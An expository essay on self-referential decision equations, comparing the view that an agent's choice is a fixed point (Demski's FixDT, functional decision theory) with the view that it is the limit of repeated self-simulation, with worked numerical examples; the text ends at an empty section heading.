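# Self-referential decision equations and repeated self-simulation

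## A decision equation that contains its own answer

In a self-referential decision equation, the unknown is an agent's choice, and that choice depends partly on itself. Such equations come up in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, whenever an agent responds to a prediction of its own behaviour. For example, a smoker trying to quit may buy cigarettes on the way home because she predicts that she will give in tonight. If she had predicted that she would hold out, she might have walked past the shop. There are two natural ways to define such an agent's choice. It can be a solution of the equation, meaning a value that makes the two sides equal, or it can be the result of the agent simulating itself simulating itself, down to some depth and from some starting guess.

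Older models of rational choice avoid the problem by placing the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so her action is a fact about that environment, and she may be unable to avoid knowing it. Standard Bayesian reasoning gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should know what the code will output. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents with more limited reasoning can run into the same problem.

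The problem also matters for machine learning theory. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study learning agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will perceive. Their reason is that other agents in the same environment are also making predictions, so to predict them, an agent has to model how they model it.

### From a prediction to an equation

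Suppose the world contains a prediction p of what an agent will do, perhaps in another person's head, on a screen, or in the agent's memory. The situation s that the agent faces depends on the prediction, so s = W(p) for some function W. The agent's way of deciding, D, turns situations into acts, so its act is a = D(W(p)). The agent's response rule, F, combines these two steps, so F(p) = D(W(p)) is what the agent does if it predicts that it will do p.

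So far nothing is circular. The circle closes with one further demand, that the prediction be correct. Then p = a, and substituting gives the decision equation:

a = F(a)

A solution, or fixed point, is an act that the response rule returns unchanged.

Being predicted is not enough to produce the loop. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the world as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm S, or a predictor of S, as a subroutine. In one of his examples a coin lands heads or tails. On heads, the program asks the agent, who has $100, to hand it over. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if the predictor finds that S would have paid on heads. With an accurate predictor, an agent that pays ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. One that refuses keeps $100 either way. The prediction depends on S, but S never receives the prediction as an input, so it can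 simply compare the two outputs and return the better one. (Dai also rules out a tempting shortcut. "Run S" does not answer the question of what to output, because the question is what S should be in the first place.)

The loop appears when the agent learns the prediction and reacts to it. With two acts, left and right, there are four possible response rules. An agent that always goes left or always goes right has one solution. An agent that does whatever the forecast says has two, which lets the forecaster steer it by choosing which one to announce, while an agent that does the opposite has none. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody can set up that last scenario as described, because either the predictor is inaccurate or it does not reveal its prediction. They compare it to mapping an unfinished road when the construction crew will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong.

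### Intervention and the formula of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its reasoning computes. If a predictor has worked out the same function, the prediction changes along with the act. Their standard test is Newcomb's problem, which involves two boxes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

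To state their rule, they need the idea of an intervention, written do(X = x). An intervention sets X to the value x from outside, replacing the equation for X with that constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) treats it formally as an operation that turns one system of equations into another. In Newcomb's problem, the output of the agent's decision function determines the act and, with 99% reliability, the prediction. The prediction determines the contents of the opaque box, and the act and the contents together determine the payoff. Setting the output to "one box" and recomputing everything that depends on it gives a 0.99 chance of a full box and an expected $990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" gives a 0.01 chance of a full box and an expected $11,000.

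No arrow in this example leads back to the decision function, so one pass outward from it determines every variable. According to *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016), models without loops keep exactly one solution under any such intervention, whereas a model with loops can have one solution before the intervention and none or several after it.

The formula of functional decision theory is:

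FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E[ V | do( FDT("P", "G", "x") = a ) ]

Here A is the set of available acts, x is what the agent has observed, V is the value of the outcome and E is an expectation. P is a probability distribution over the variables in the agent's model, and G is a graph of how changing one variable, which may be the output of a mathematical function, alters the others. The argmax returns the act with the highest expected value.

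The formula refers to itself in one place, inside the do. The FDT on the left is the function being defined, while FDT("P", "G", "x") on the right names a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of that function on those same inputs. (The quotation marks replace the underlining in the original.) The model therefore contains a variable whose name describes the model. Yudkowsky and Soares call this harmless, and they are right on this narrow point. An agent can have a variable for a quantity without knowing its value, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. An earlier formula, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), also refers to itself, with the words "this computation" inside the probability.

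The formula takes P and G as inputs, so it does not provide a way to compute the value from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody has yet shown how to derive G, and they describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

P can contain a decision equation of its own, as their discussion of a rival theory shows. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Their evidential agent, Eve, faces Newcomb's problem with some prior probability p that she will take one box. If p is 0, she cannot evaluate one-boxing, because conditioning on an event of probability 0 is undefined, and she takes both boxes. If p is above 0, she takes one. In the notation of response rules, r(0) = 0 and r(p) = 1 for every other p, so both 0 and 1 are solutions. If she starts out certain of either act, she will perform it, and the evidential formula does not determine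 which certainty she should start with.

Yudkowsky and Soares count this against evidential theory, and their own agent does not depend on such a prior in Newcomb's problem. But suppose the observation x includes a forecast of the agent's act. Their formula then assigns an act to each possible forecast, and that assignment is a response rule F. Which forecast, if any, F returns unchanged is a further question that the formula does not settle. (This last step is an inference from the formula rather than part of their case for it.)

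### The regress in timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky had met a harder version of the problem eight years earlier, while working on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. His later paper *Timeless Decision Theory* also represents the decision-maker as a computational process. In a 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, he wrote that the theory worked only where the other agents' decisions were functions of one argument, the decision-maker's own choice. Newcomb's problem meets this condition by stipulation. The prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, meets it when the players reason identically, since each can expect the other to make the same choice.

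An agent A might have the policy of cooperating with another agent B only if B cooperates exactly when A does. If B has a similar policy, A's condition contains B's condition, which contains A's again. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how to resolve this "infinite regress of conditionality" in general, except where the situation was predictably symmetric. The equation a = F(a) is the simplest related case, because its unknown is a single act rather than a whole pattern of dependence.

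Programs that predict by simulation face a similar regress. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes players who each run the other's program before moving, so player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end. Game theory usually avoids this regress by assuming that the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Wyeth and colleagues object that it is unclear why the players should learn to play any particular equilibrium. A similar objection applies to the decision equation, because showing that a solution exists does not show how an agent would reach it.

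### Why probabilities replace acts

The decision equation for the contrary agent above has no solution because the agent has only two acts to choose from and switches from one to the other. An agent that reasons well can do the same. Suppose an agent wins a dollar whenever its act differs from a prediction it has seen. Its best response is to go right if the prediction is "left" and left if the prediction is "right", so its decision equation over acts has no solution.

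If the unknown is a probability and the response to it is continuous, the decision equation always has a solution. Let p be the probability that an agent gives to its own act, and r(p) the probability with which it then acts. The equation is p = r(p). Since r(p) lies between 0 and 1, the difference r(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. The difference is continuous, so it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1. For many probabilities at once, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a solution if the space of possible distributions is compact, which roughly means closed and bounded.

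Probabilities do not guarantee a solution if the response rule is discontinuous. In *FixDT* (short for fixed-point decision theory), Demski considers a claim that is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below one half. The response rule returns 1 for any probability below one half and 0 for any other, so it never returns the probability it was given. Replacing the jump with a steep slope, from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, gives a solution at p = 0.5.

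It is less clear whether an agent is entitled to make that replacement. Demski himself raises the objection that if the rule describes how the world reacts to a belief, there is no obvious reason for the world to react continuously. He answers that the rule describes the agent's own process of forming beliefs, and that continuity is a limit on how finely the agent can know itself. That seems a fair description of many real agents, but it changes the problem, and an actual switch with a sharp threshold still has no solution.

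Another way to avoid the paradox is to randomise at the threshold. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and Taylor (2015) describe an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It avoids paradox by answering some questions at random. Wyeth and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that queries the device about which of two symbols the machine is more likely to print, then prints the less likely one. The only consistent answer is a fair coin flip, so the machine prints each symbol half the time.

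Demski also supplies a physical picture. He imagines wiring a robot's motor to the robot's own prediction about the motor, so that the prediction does the work of a decision. Suppose the motor turns on with probability r(p) when the robot predicts p. Three such rules will serve as test cases:

| Response rule | What the wiring does | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p | follows the prediction, but pulls it towards the middle | 0.5 |
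| r(p) = 1 − p | reverses the prediction | 0.5 |
| r(p) = 3p² − 2p³ | exaggerates the prediction | 0, 0.5 and 1 |

If a robot predicts that it will turn its motor on with probability 0.9, the actual probability is 0.74 under the first rule, 0.1 under the second and 0.972 under the third. For the third rule, p = r(p) rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the three solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1.

### Simulating the answer instead of solving for it

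An agent could also leave the equation alone and run itself. To find out what it will do, it runs a copy of itself, which runs a copy of itself, and so on. Left like that, the program never halts, so some innermost copy has to return a value without simulating anything. Call that value the starting guess. Self-simulation of depth n is then a four-line program:

```
def simulate(n):
    if n == 0:
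        return guess
    return F(simulate(n - 1))
```

At depth 0 the program returns the guess, at depth 1 it returns F(guess), and at depth 2, F(F(guess)). Each level applies F to the result of the level below, so by induction `simulate(n)` is F applied n times to the starting guess. When the prediction is a probability, r takes the place of F.

With the first rule and a starting guess of 0, depths 1, 2 and 3 give 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392, while the solution is 0.5. Whether greater depth brings the output closer to a solution depends on the rule. If the guess is already a solution, every depth returns it. The procedure also gives an answer when the equation has no solution. For example, with a starting guess of "left", the agent that does the opposite of its forecast goes right at depth 3 and left at depth 4.

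If an agent actually decides by simulating itself, does the equation define its choice, with simulation as one way to look for a solution, or does the simulation define it, whether or not its output solves the equation?

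## Treating the answer as a solution and choosing the best one

On the equilibrium view, the equation defines the agent's choice, and simulation is at most one way of looking for it. Demski sets out the fullest version of this view in *FixDT*, and credits most of the ideas to Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others. The basic reason for the view is that a prediction makes itself false if it does not solve the equation. For instance, the robot whose wiring reverses its predictions could work out before settling on 0.9 that 0.9 would be wrong. Another attraction, though Demski does not argue from it, is that the set of solutions does not depend on where a simulation starts or how deep it goes.

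### Beliefs as functions

Demski begins with magic that works only for people who believe in it, such as the station wall that Harry Potter can walk through if he expects to. Someone who wants the magic to work should believe it will. An ordinary Bayesian agent cannot follow this advice, because it starts with a fixed probability distribution over what will happen. The magic works for it only if it happened to start out believing.

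Demski therefore represents a belief as a function b, which takes one probability distribution and returns another. If the agent settles on the distribution p, b(p) is what it thinks would happen. An ordinary prior is the special case where b returns the same distribution for every input. The response rule r(p) is the case where only one probability matters.

An agent can average such functions, much as it would ordinary hypotheses, and none of them has to describe the whole world. One function might set the chance of rain to 1/5 and otherwise change as little as possible. Another might only rule out cases where it rains and the match goes ahead, or it stays dry and the match is off. Any weighted average of the two has a solution in which the chance of rain is 1/5 and the match is off exactly when it rains.

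### Two constraints and a theorem

Demski places two constraints on the agent. The epistemic constraint is that it must settle on a solution, a distribution p with b(p) = p. The instrumental constraint is that, out of all the solutions, it must take one with the highest expected utility:

p* = argmax over { p : b(p) = p } of E_p[ U ]

In *All of SMK's Comments + Replies*, Sylvester Kollin, writing as SMK, pointed Demski to a case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves that shows why he needs both the epistemic and the instrumental constraint. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of getting across equals his confidence that he will. Here r(p) = p, so every probability from 0 to 1 is a solution, and the epistemic constraint rules none of them out. If Bob would rather get across than fall, the instrumental constraint selects 1.

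Neither constraint helps if there are no solutions. To guarantee one, Demski uses Brouwer's theorem, which in its general form covers any continuous function from a compact, convex, finite-dimensional set to itself. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) The contrary agent with two acts has no solution because two separate points are not a convex set. Allowing probabilities adds the line between them, which makes the set convex.

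Compactness can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose an agent always names the whole number one higher than the number it predicts, so its response rule moves all the probability up one step. A solution would have to give 0 no probability, so 1 would also get none, and so on for every number, which means no solution exists. With finitely many outcomes, the set of distributions is always compact and convex, so only continuity needs to be checked. The same conditions ensure that a best solution exists, because the solutions form a compact set and expected utility varies continuously over it.

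Demski also mentions a looser condition, based on a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, that lets b return a set of distributions. Even the claim that is true exactly when its probability is below one half then has a solution. If b may return anything from 0 to 1 when the probability is one half, then one half is a solution.

### A best solution that simulation misses

Brouwer's theorem does not give the agent a way to reach a solution, and an agent that simulates itself may be unable to reach the best one. The S-shaped rule r(p) = 3p² − 2p³ can show this if the utilities are chosen carefully. If the robot cares only about whether a single motor turns on, its expected utility is linear in p, so either p = 0 or p = 1 is always at least as good as p = 0.5.

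Suppose the robot has two identical motors that operate a valve. Both follow the same prediction p, and each turns on with probability r(p), independently of the other. If exactly one motor runs, the valve opens, which has utility 10. If both run, the valve jams, and if neither runs, it stays shut. Both of these outcomes have utility 0. At a solution, r(p) = p, so the expected utility is 10 × 2p(1 − p). This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and 5 when p is 0.5. Demski's constraints therefore select p = 0.5.

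Repeated simulation from a starting guess of 0.51 gives about 0.515 at depth 1, 0.575 at depth 5 and 0.925 at depth 10, and it keeps heading for 1. From 0.49 it heads for 0 in the same way. To see why, write the guess as 0.5 + d:

r(0.5 + d) = 0.5 + 1.5d − 2d³

Each level multiplies a small error by about 1.5. This makes 0.5 a repelling solution, which nearby values move away from, while 0 and 1 are attracting solutions, which nearby values move towards. Only a starting guess of 0.5 gives 0.5, whatever the depth.

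### Searching instead of iterating

SMK raised this gap with Demski in general terms, noting that a solution might exist without the agent ever converging on it or reaching it through deliberation. Demski replied that the agent has to use exhaustive search or another procedure that is sure to find a solution. Iteration is sure to work under the conditions of Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem, but Demski pointed out that moving to such a setting often leaves only one solution, so the agent has nothing to choose. For example, the only solution for the rule r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p is 0.5, so a robot that badly wants its motor on and one that badly wants it off must both settle on 0.5. Demski said he would have to rewrite the epistemic constraint for settings where iteration might not converge. He also suspected that the philosopher Brian Skyrms's step-by-step model of deliberation would make it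 harder to satisfy both constraints.

When there is only one probability, a solution is easy to search for. For the S-shaped rule, r(p) − p is −0.084 at p = 0.3 and +0.048 at p = 0.6, so there is a solution between them. At 0.45 the difference is about −0.025, so there is a solution between 0.45 and 0.6. Repeatedly halving the range this way closes in on 0.5, even though 0.5 is repelling.

The search would be much harder for a mind with very many interlocking beliefs. The 2026 post *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* objects that on Demski's theory an agent must identify every global equilibrium of its beliefs before it can do anything. In the post's example, a runner has a 0.36 chance of winning a race if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she does not. She gives herself a 0.25 chance of training, which makes her overall chance of winning 0.12. Her belief about training is self-fulfilling, so any probability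 she assigns to training is a solution. Demski's agent would compare all these solutions and choose a probability of 1.

The post instead proposes a slight upward pull on her credence in winning. Evidence roughly fixes the two conditional chances, so the pull mostly raises her credence that she will train, which may rise almost to 1. This avoids the search, but the post concedes that such an agent might get stuck in a local equilibrium, whereas Demski's agent can go directly to the best one.

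### Whether the agent can learn its own response rule

A search over solutions is only as good as the function b that the agent uses. Demski wants the agent to learn b from experience. Part of the appeal of his theory is that it needs no separate list of actions, because an action is any part of the world that responds to the agent's probabilities, as a typist's fingers respond to what she expects to type. This advantage is small if a designer still has to tell the agent which parts respond.

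Let b_true be the function that gives the world's real response to a prediction p. If the agent could try out each prediction and observe b_true(p), learning would be ordinary curve fitting. However, it observes only whether events happen, and only under the prediction it has settled on. Demski supposes that the agent holds a weighted average of several hypotheses about b. After each event, weight moves to the hypotheses whose outputs differed from the agent's prediction in the direction of the actual outcome. For example, if the agent gave an event probability 1/2, a hypothesis returned 1/3, and the event did not happen, that hypothesis gains weight.

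His main objection to his own theory is a case with two hypotheses. The true one has a good solution and a bad one. The rival hypothesis moves every prediction halfway to the bad solution:

b_false(p) = ½p + ½p_bad

Demski leaves the true hypothesis unspecified, but the valve robot can supply some numbers. Let the S-shaped rule be true, take 0 as the bad solution, and give the two hypotheses equal weight. The robot then believes

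b(p) = ½(3p² − 2p³) + ½(½p)

Setting b(p) = p gives either p = 0 or p² − 1.5p + 0.75 = 0. The quadratic has no real roots, so 0 is the only solution. The robot therefore predicts that its motors will stay off, and they do. Both hypotheses return 0 for a prediction of 0, so neither gains or loses weight, and the robot never discovers that it could have settled on 0.5. With these numbers, 0 is the only solution whenever the rival hypothesis has more than a fifth of the weight.

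Demski calls this a sketch of reasons for pessimism rather than an impossibility proof. The problem is still serious because it arises even when the true hypothesis is among the candidates from the start, which is usually the easiest case for learning. He compares it to a known weakness of futarchy, the proposal to make decisions using betting markets. Someone who bets enough money that an option will turn out badly can stop it from being chosen, and then gets the money back because nobody ever tests the bet. Demski thinks Caspar Oesterheld's decision markets may be the best remedy for that weakness, but he has no specific proposal for combining them with his theory. Self-fulfilling prophecies remain a gap in related work. The model in *What comes with cheap math?*, a 2026 post about trust between idealised market-like reasoners, leaves them out.

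One commenter on Demski's post thought this was an ordinary limit of experience. If doing a handstand under the full moon with a burning banknote between your toes would bring about utopia, you would never find that out either. The commenter added that a false hypothesis would lose weight as soon as the agent tried the good solution. That is true of the valve robot, since at 0.5 the rival returns 0.25 while each motor runs half the time. But under the epistemic constraint, the robot can try 0.5 only if 0.5 already solves its current belief. Demski accepted the comparison with the handstand and said the difficulty counts against his theory only in the sense that everyone would be happier without it.

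### Settling for attracting solutions

Attracting solutions look easier to learn. If the valve robot predicts 0.9, its motors turn on more often than that, so experience favours hypotheses that return more than 0.9, and the robot's prediction rises towards 1. The motors also turn on more often than predicted if it predicts 0.51, so experience favours hypotheses that lead away from 0.5. Demski infers that an agent might learn the attracting solutions of b_true even if it cannot learn the rest of the function.

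A different commenter on *FixDT* asked what was so bad about staying with the attracting solutions, and sketched how an agent could learn them. The agent observes two systems, A and B, each of which can be in one of two positions. It controls one system and the other is a fair coin, but it does not know which is which. If it predicts the first position with probability x for the system it controls, that position comes up with probability

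f(x) = ½ + ½ ∛(2x − 1)

This rule has attracting solutions at 0 and 1 and a repelling one at ½. Let w be the weight that the agent gives to the hypothesis that it controls A. Its prediction x for A must satisfy x = w f(x) + ½(1 − w), and the solutions are ½ and ½ ± ½w^(3/2). At w = ½ the highest solution is about 0.68. If the agent settles on it and really does control A, the first position comes up about 85% of the time. A fair coin would be very unlikely to do this for long, so w rises. At w = 0.9 the highest solution is about 0.93, and as w approaches 1 the agent gains full control.

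The commenter then replaced the cube root with a cube, so that f(x) = ½ + ½(2x − 1)³ and the solutions at 0 and 1 become repelling. Now ½ is the only solution for any w below 1. At ½, both systems are fair coins under both hypotheses, so the agent cannot learn from its observations which one it controls.

This supports Demski's view of what an agent can learn, but it does not show that the learnable solutions are good enough. He had already warned in the post that attracting solutions can be terrible and repelling ones wonderful. For example, the valve robot's two attracting solutions are worth 0, while its repelling one is worth 5. Whether a solution is attracting depends on how the world responds to predictions, and that response need not benefit the agent.

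A designer could choose the wiring to suit the agent. Demski considers motors that shift the agent's probabilities towards better outcomes before acting on them. He borrows this idea from active inference, a theory in which an agent's predictions drive its movements. With these motors, only the best acts would be solutions. But the motors would then make part of the decision, and Demski remarks that they might as well make all of it by picking the best act, which is classical decision theory again.

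Often nobody can choose how a forecast affects the outcome. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. The network reports as accurately as it can, and when more than one forecast would prove accurate, it publishes the one that leads to the fewest runs. Each week brings about 5% more runs than the network forecast. A forecast of no runs would come true, but that solution is repelling, meaning that repeated corrections move any other forecast further from it. A forecast of 100 runs brings 105, a corrected forecast of 105 brings about 110, and after ten corrections the forecast is about 163.

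The network's executives then ask for forecasts 10% below the honest figure. If viewers believe the published numbers, an honest forecast of 100 appears as 90 and leads to 94.5 runs, and the total falls from week to week. Demski doubts that such numbers should still be called probabilities, since the network no longer tries to make them accurate. Viewers may notice the discount and add it back, in which case an honest forecast of 100 leads to 105 runs again.

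## Treating the answer as the limit of repeated self-simulation

On the limit view, an agent's choice is the value that self-simulation approaches as its depth grows without bound. If g is the starting guess and rⁿ(g) stands for r applied n times to g, then

choice = lim rⁿ(g) as n → ∞

The limit view includes a procedure for finding an answer, whereas Demski has to require that his agent find the solutions somehow, by exhaustive search if necessary. It also gives at most one answer for each starting guess, even when the decision equation has several solutions. Researchers in economics and causal modelling have long read equations with loops in a similar way, as rules for repeatedly updating values. They were concerned with markets and gene networks, however, and don't claim that this reading applies to an agent making a decision.

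When r is continuous, any answer the limit view gives is also a solution under the equilibrium view. Suppose the outputs converge to some value L. Applying r to each output gives the next output, so the results also converge to L. By continuity, they converge to r(L) too, so r(L) = L. If the outputs don't converge, the limit view gives no answer.

If the rule is discontinuous, the limit of repeated self-simulation may not solve the decision equation. Suppose a robot turns its motor on with half the probability it predicts, unless it predicts exactly 0, in which case it turns the motor on for certain. Starting from a guess of 1, the outputs are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so the limit is 0. But a robot that predicts 0 acts with probability 1. The decision equation has no solution here, and treating the limit as the answer gives a prediction that would be false if the robot adopted it.

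### Equations as update rules

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes. If the model has no loops, as in Newcomb's problem, one pass through the equations computes every value. When there is a loop, no variable in it can be computed first, and it is not obvious what the equations mean.

Fisher (1967), in *A Correspondence Principle for Simultaneous Equation Models*, reasoned that causation takes time, so consumers respond to the income they had a moment ago. Equations in which consumption and income determine each other at the same instant are therefore an approximation, valid when the delays are very short. Economic statistics are usually averages over a much longer period, such as a year. Fisher let the delay shrink to zero while holding outside influences constant, and asked when those averages would satisfy the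 simultaneous equations. He required the average of the repeatedly updated values to approach the solution from every starting point.

He took a model's failure on this test to mean that either an equation was wrong or sampling error had distorted the estimates. He tried the test on a 23-equation version of the Klein–Goldberger model of the economy and on about 140 smaller models, which he made by fixing some of its variables from outside. The full model converged, as did all but 34 of the smaller ones. All 34 contained the equations for hours worked and for the number of wage and salary workers, so he had a tentative reason to re-examine those two.

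Researchers on causality took up similar readings. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) credits Strotz and Wold, and separately Peter Spirtes, with interpreting a system with loops through a unique stable fixed point. In *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) attribute the update-rule reading to Spirtes's 1995 work and four later papers. One of the four, *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* by Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues (2012), restates Fisher's result about averages and adds a simpler version in which the observed value is the state the system converged to. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) uses the same idea to generate data, applying the equations repeatedly until the values settle. The values can fail to settle, and the paper considers only systems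 where they do.

Mooij and colleagues prefer a different reading. They start from differential equations, which describe continuous change, and derive the structural equations from the states in which all change has stopped. Many different processes can stop in the same states, so we cannot tell from the structural equations which process led there. This is a fair objection to reading an update rule into any equation with a loop, though it has less force for an agent that actually runs copies of itself, because its program fixes the process. Still, the decision equation a = F(a) cannot justify the limit view by itself. That view also requires the assumption that the agent works by nested simulation rather than, say, by adjusting its prediction in small steps.

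### When the starting guess stops mattering

Whether the limit exists, and whether it depends on the guess, varies with the response rule. Here are the outputs for the three test rules:

| Depth | 0.2 + 0.6p, from 0 | 1 − p, from 0 | 3p² − 2p³, from 0.4 | 3p² − 2p³, from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
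| 4 | 0.435 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.461 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.477 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The limit view works best for rules like 0.2 + 0.6p. This rule is a contraction, meaning that for some fixed k below 1 and any two inputs p and q,

|r(p) − r(q)| ≤ k |p − q|

Here k is 0.6. Banach's fixed-point theorem, from 1922, says that a contraction on a complete space has exactly one solution, and that repeated application reaches it from every starting point. (A space is complete, roughly, if it has no gaps where a limit ought to be. The probabilities from 0 to 1 qualify.) The theorem also limits the error at depth n. Writing p* for the solution,

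|rⁿ(g) − p*| ≤ kⁿ / (1 − k) × |r(g) − g|

The last factor is the size of the first step, from the guess to the output at depth 1. Each later step is at most k times as long as the one before it, so after n levels the remaining steps are at most kⁿ, kⁿ⁺¹, kⁿ⁺² and so on times the first step. Together, they add up to at most kⁿ/(1 − k) times the first step.

For 0.2 + 0.6p from a guess of 0, the first step is 0.2, so the bound is 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ, or about 0.003 at depth 10. The bound is exact for this rule because each step is 0.6 times the last and goes in the same direction. The output at depth 10 is 0.497 from a guess of 0 and 0.503 from a guess of 1, so the starting guess barely matters. An agent with this rule can also work out in advance how deep to go. For example, 13 levels are enough to get within 0.001 of the solution.

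Without a fixed shrinking factor, repeated simulation can converge very slowly. The rule r(p) = p − p²/2 also brings any two probabilities closer together, but the factor by which it shrinks the gap approaches 1 as they near 0. Repeated simulation still approaches the rule's unique solution, 0, but from a guess of 1, the output is about 0.139 at depth 10 and about 0.019 at depth 100.

Contractions are a poor test of the limit view against its rival, however, because both views must name the one solution.

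### Testing a solution by its slope

Few interesting rules are contractions over their whole range. To see what happens near one particular solution p*, start a small distance d away from it. If r is smooth,

r(p* + d) ≈ p* + r′(p*) × d

where r′(p*) is the slope of r at the solution. Each level of simulation therefore multiplies a small error by roughly the slope. If the slope is between −1 and 1, errors shrink and the solution is attracting. If it is above 1 or below −1, errors grow and the solution is repelling.

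The approximation is safe as long as the slope varies continuously. If the slope's absolute value is below 1 at p*, it stays below some k less than 1 throughout a small interval around p*. As in Banach's argument, each level of simulation multiplies the distance between p* and any guess in that interval by at most k, so the guess stays in the interval and the same reasoning applies at the next level.

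The slope of 3p² − 2p³ is 6p(1 − p). At 0.5 the slope is 1.5, the factor by which the valve robot's errors grew. At 0 and 1 it is 0, so nearby values converge to these two solutions very quickly. Close to 0 the rule is roughly 3p², so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0003 one level later.

A negative slope puts successive outputs on opposite sides of the solution. The rule 0.95 − 0.9p has slope −0.9, and from a guess of 0 it gives 0.95, 0.095, 0.8645 and so on, converging to 0.5. The steep line that replaced Demski's paradoxical jump has slope −50. Its solution is also 0.5, but a simulation that starts at 0.5001 returns 0.495, then 0.75, and then alternates between 0 and 1.

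The test is inconclusive when the slope is exactly 1 or −1. The rule p − p²/2 has slope 1 at its solution and converges, but the rule 1 − p has slope −1 and does not.

### Odd and even depths

The decision equation for 1 − p has one solution, 0.5. But if the robot starts from a guess of 0, it turns its motor on at every odd depth and leaves it off at every even depth. If it starts from 0.3, its output alternates between 0.7 and 0.3. The outputs never settle unless the guess is exactly 0.5, so the limit view assigns this robot no choice. Picking some large depth instead would be arbitrary, because a robot that simulates itself to depth 1,000 does the opposite of one that goes to depth 1,001, and nothing about their wiring or situation favours either depth.

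Averaging the outputs over many depths solves this problem. From a guess of 0, the average over depths 1 to n is exactly 0.5 when n is even and 0.5 + 1/(2n) when n is odd, so it approaches 0.5. An agent that drew its depth at random from a long range would act with probability close to 0.5. Fisher had a separate reason to average, because his data were already averages. For linear equations, his condition rules out a slope of 1 but allows a slope of −1, so 1 − p satisfies it.

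The repair depends on the rule r being linear, though. If r is linear, applying it to the average of the first n outputs, x₁ to xₙ, gives the average of x₂ to xₙ₊₁. These two averages differ by (xₙ₊₁ − x₁)/n, which goes to zero as n grows if the outputs stay bounded. So if the average converges, its limit is a solution.

When the rule is not linear, the average can converge to a number that does not solve the equation. This happens for almost every guess with the rule 1 − p². Its single solution is about 0.618, where the slope is about −1.24, so the solution is repelling. From a guess of 0, the outputs again alternate between 1 and 0, and their average again approaches 0.5. But a robot that predicts 0.5 acts with probability 0.75. From a guess of 0.5, the outputs run 0.75, 0.4375, 0.809, 0.346 and 0.880, and soon alternate between values close to 0 and 1. Fisher noted that one has to check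 separately whether a converged average is the solution, though he found no such failures in his own tests.

### When the starting guess decides

The S-shaped rule 3p² − 2p³ has the opposite problem. Its outputs settle down quickly, but the value they settle on depends on where they start. Subtracting the input from the output gives

r(p) − p = p(2p − 1)(1 − p)

which is negative between 0 and 0.5 and positive between 0.5 and 1. Any guess between 0 and 0.5 therefore drifts down at every level. It cannot go below 0, so it must converge, and by continuity it must converge to a solution. The only solution below 0.5 is 0. By the same argument, any guess between 0.5 and 1 climbs to 1. The set of guesses that lead to a given solution is its basin of attraction. Here 0 has the basin from 0 up to but not including 0.5, and 1 has everything above 0.5. The repelling solution at 0.5 has a basin of one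 point, which is the boundary between the other two.

Averaging doesn't change the limit under this rule, because the running average of a convergent sequence converges to the same value. The average still goes to 0 from an initial guess of 0.4 and to 1 from 0.6.

The limit view gives one answer where the equation allows several, but only after someone has supplied a starting guess. If two robots have the same S-shaped wiring, goals and information, but one starts from 0.49 and the other from 0.51, one leaves its motor off and the other turns it on. That may be acceptable if the question is what these robots will do. The smoker from the beginning could have the same response rule as a friend and end up with different habits because she has always expected to give in. But if the question is what an agent ought to do, the starting guess needs its own justification, which the limit view does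 not provide.

The precedent from causal modelling does not help choose between several answers either. Fisher assumes that there is only one solution, or that prior considerations rule out all the others. The reading that *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* attributes to Strotz and Wold and to Spirtes requires a unique stable fixed point. Mooij and colleagues call a system stable only if it converges to the same equilibrium from every initial state. They add that one could require this only for a certain set of initial states, which amounts to staying inside a single basin. The established reading therefore uses repeated updating to say what a loop with one answer means, and using it to choose between several answers is a new step that needs its own defence.

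### Loops with more than one variable

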